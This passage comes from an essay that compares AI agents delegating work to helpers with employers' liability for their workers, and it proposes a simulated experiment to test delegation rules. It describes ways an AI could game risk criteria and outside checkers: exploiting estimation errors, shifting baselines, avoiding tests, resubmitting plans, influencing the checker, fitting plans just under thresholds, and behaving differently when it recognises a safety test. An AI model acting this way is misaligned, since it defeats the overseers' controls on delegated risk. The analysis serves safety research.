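
1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent.

If the AI then picks the most profitable plan that seems to pass, it will almost certainly pick a dangerous one. A judge who makes mistakes at the same rate does much less damage, because he sees one case at a time and the employer did not choose that case because the judge would get it wrong.

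The AI can also change the baseline. Suppose an earlier job weakened the company's security, so that the chance of unauthorised access is now 3.5 per cent even if the AI doesn't do the address work. Handing over the administrator's credentials then adds only 0.5 percentage points. The problem is worse if the baseline is whatever would happen if the AI stopped acting now, because a helper that is already running would carry on either way, and nothing it did would count as an increase. Designers would have to fix the baseline at the situation before the AI began the project.

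The AI can also benefit from not testing a helper. A test may show that the risk is 4 points, while without one the AI may go on estimating half a point. Arlen found the same problem with firms that have to pay for the wrongdoing they uncover. The AI's goal should therefore depend on what a reasonable test would have revealed.

Employers also try to get around the law, for instance by using contractors who cannot pay judgments. But courts decide whether an employer is liable, and they can respond to such tactics in later cases. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be an outside checker that chooses the baseline and estimates the increase. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent that can't judge whether another agent is trustworthy should consult such a checker before passing on its permissions.

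The checker should limit resubmissions or demand records of how similar jobs turned out. If it has the same 5 per cent error rate and the AI may submit ten versions of a dangerous plan, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40 per cent. A very capable AI might also influence the checker itself. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a related worry about AI agents that help make and enforce the laws that bind them.

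If an outside checker applies the criterion, the criterion serves mainly as a rule for granting permissions. It may still be a good rule, but it doesn't remove any reason the AI had to want the broad credentials. Soares and colleagues hoped for a system that never has such reasons, but the criterion does not provide one.

### Intended, foreseen or made likelier

A simpler goal would count only the results the AI intended its helper to produce. This resembles the motive test, except that it depends on the delegator's purpose instead of the worker's. It would leave out the unauthorised access in the address example, because the AI wanted only correct addresses.

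It would also require a way of telling what an AI intends. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues distinguish realists, who look for an actual mental state, from interpretivists, who ascribe whatever intention best explains and predicts behaviour. Participants at their workshop were evenly split about which approach suits humans, but most preferred some form of interpretivism for AI systems. An interpretivist could say that an AI which repeatedly chooses careless helpers intends the results. But that judgment would depend on a pattern of behaviour, so it would come only after the first few harms.

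Counting every foreseen result would include too much. An AI can foresee that a server will fail once in a thousand days, just as a large employer can foresee that some of its staff will commit burglaries at the weekend. This rule would also give an AI an incentive to foresee less.

Considering intention covers one case that the criterion misses. Suppose an AI gives a helper more access than it needs, hoping the helper will steal a rival's designs. The extra access raises the chance of a theft by only half a percentage point. An employer that orders a wrong is liable for its own conduct, however unlikely the worker was to succeed. An AI's goal should likewise count an intended harm, however small the increase in its chance. The table compares the rules, using the criterion in its original form with a threshold of 1 percentage point.

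| What the goal counts | Misuse of broad credentials (adds 3.9 points) | Hardware fault (adds 0) | Theft the AI hoped for (adds 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's own acts | No | No | No |
| Intended results | No | No | Yes |
| All foreseen results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results made materially likelier | Yes | No | No |
| Intended results and those made materially likelier | Yes | No | Yes |

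The last rule gives the right answer in all three cases. It also leaves room for the AI to misjudge its own intentions and estimates.

### What an experiment could measure

Researchers could test these rules in a simulated company with no real data at risk. An AI model would receive a series of projects and could do the work itself or hand parts of it to helpers, choosing which credentials each helper gets. Some helpers would stick to their tasks, and others would take any shortcut available.

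The researchers would first need to know the true increase in risk for each kind of hand-off, so they would run each many times and compare the results with runs in which nobody did the work. A thousand runs of each would easily distinguish a 4 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk, since they should produce about 40 cases of unauthorised access and one case respectively. But they would need roughly 23,500 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing small jobs in batches of forty would take fewer runs.

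The researchers could then run the same projects under different goals. One goal would count only the AI's own acts, and another would count everything that went wrong while a helper was working. Two more would apply the criterion, one using the AI's own estimates and the other using an outside checker's. For each goal, they would record how often unauthorised access occurred, how much work the AI delegated, and whether it tried to gain control of machines or accounts the job did not require. If the earlier arguments are right, the goal that ignores helpers should produce the most unauthorised access, and the goal that counts everything should produce the least delegation or the most attempts at control.

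The most informative figure would probably be the gap between the AI's estimate of the added risk and the measured risk. The researchers should calculate it separately for the plans the AI chose and for all the plans it considered. Across all the plans, merely imprecise estimates would be too high for some and too low for others. But if the AI tends to choose plans whose risk it underestimated, the chosen plans would be much riskier than it had estimated.

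They could also look for hand-offs bunched just below the threshold, then move the threshold from 1 point to 2. If the bunching moved with it, the AI would be fitting its plans to the rule, but if the bunching stayed where it was, it would more likely come from the nature of the jobs.

Even with enough runs, an AI might delegate more carefully in the simulation than at work because, as Kolt and colleagues note, AI systems sometimes recognise safety tests. Careless delegation in such a test would therefore be stronger evidence about the AI than careful delegation.
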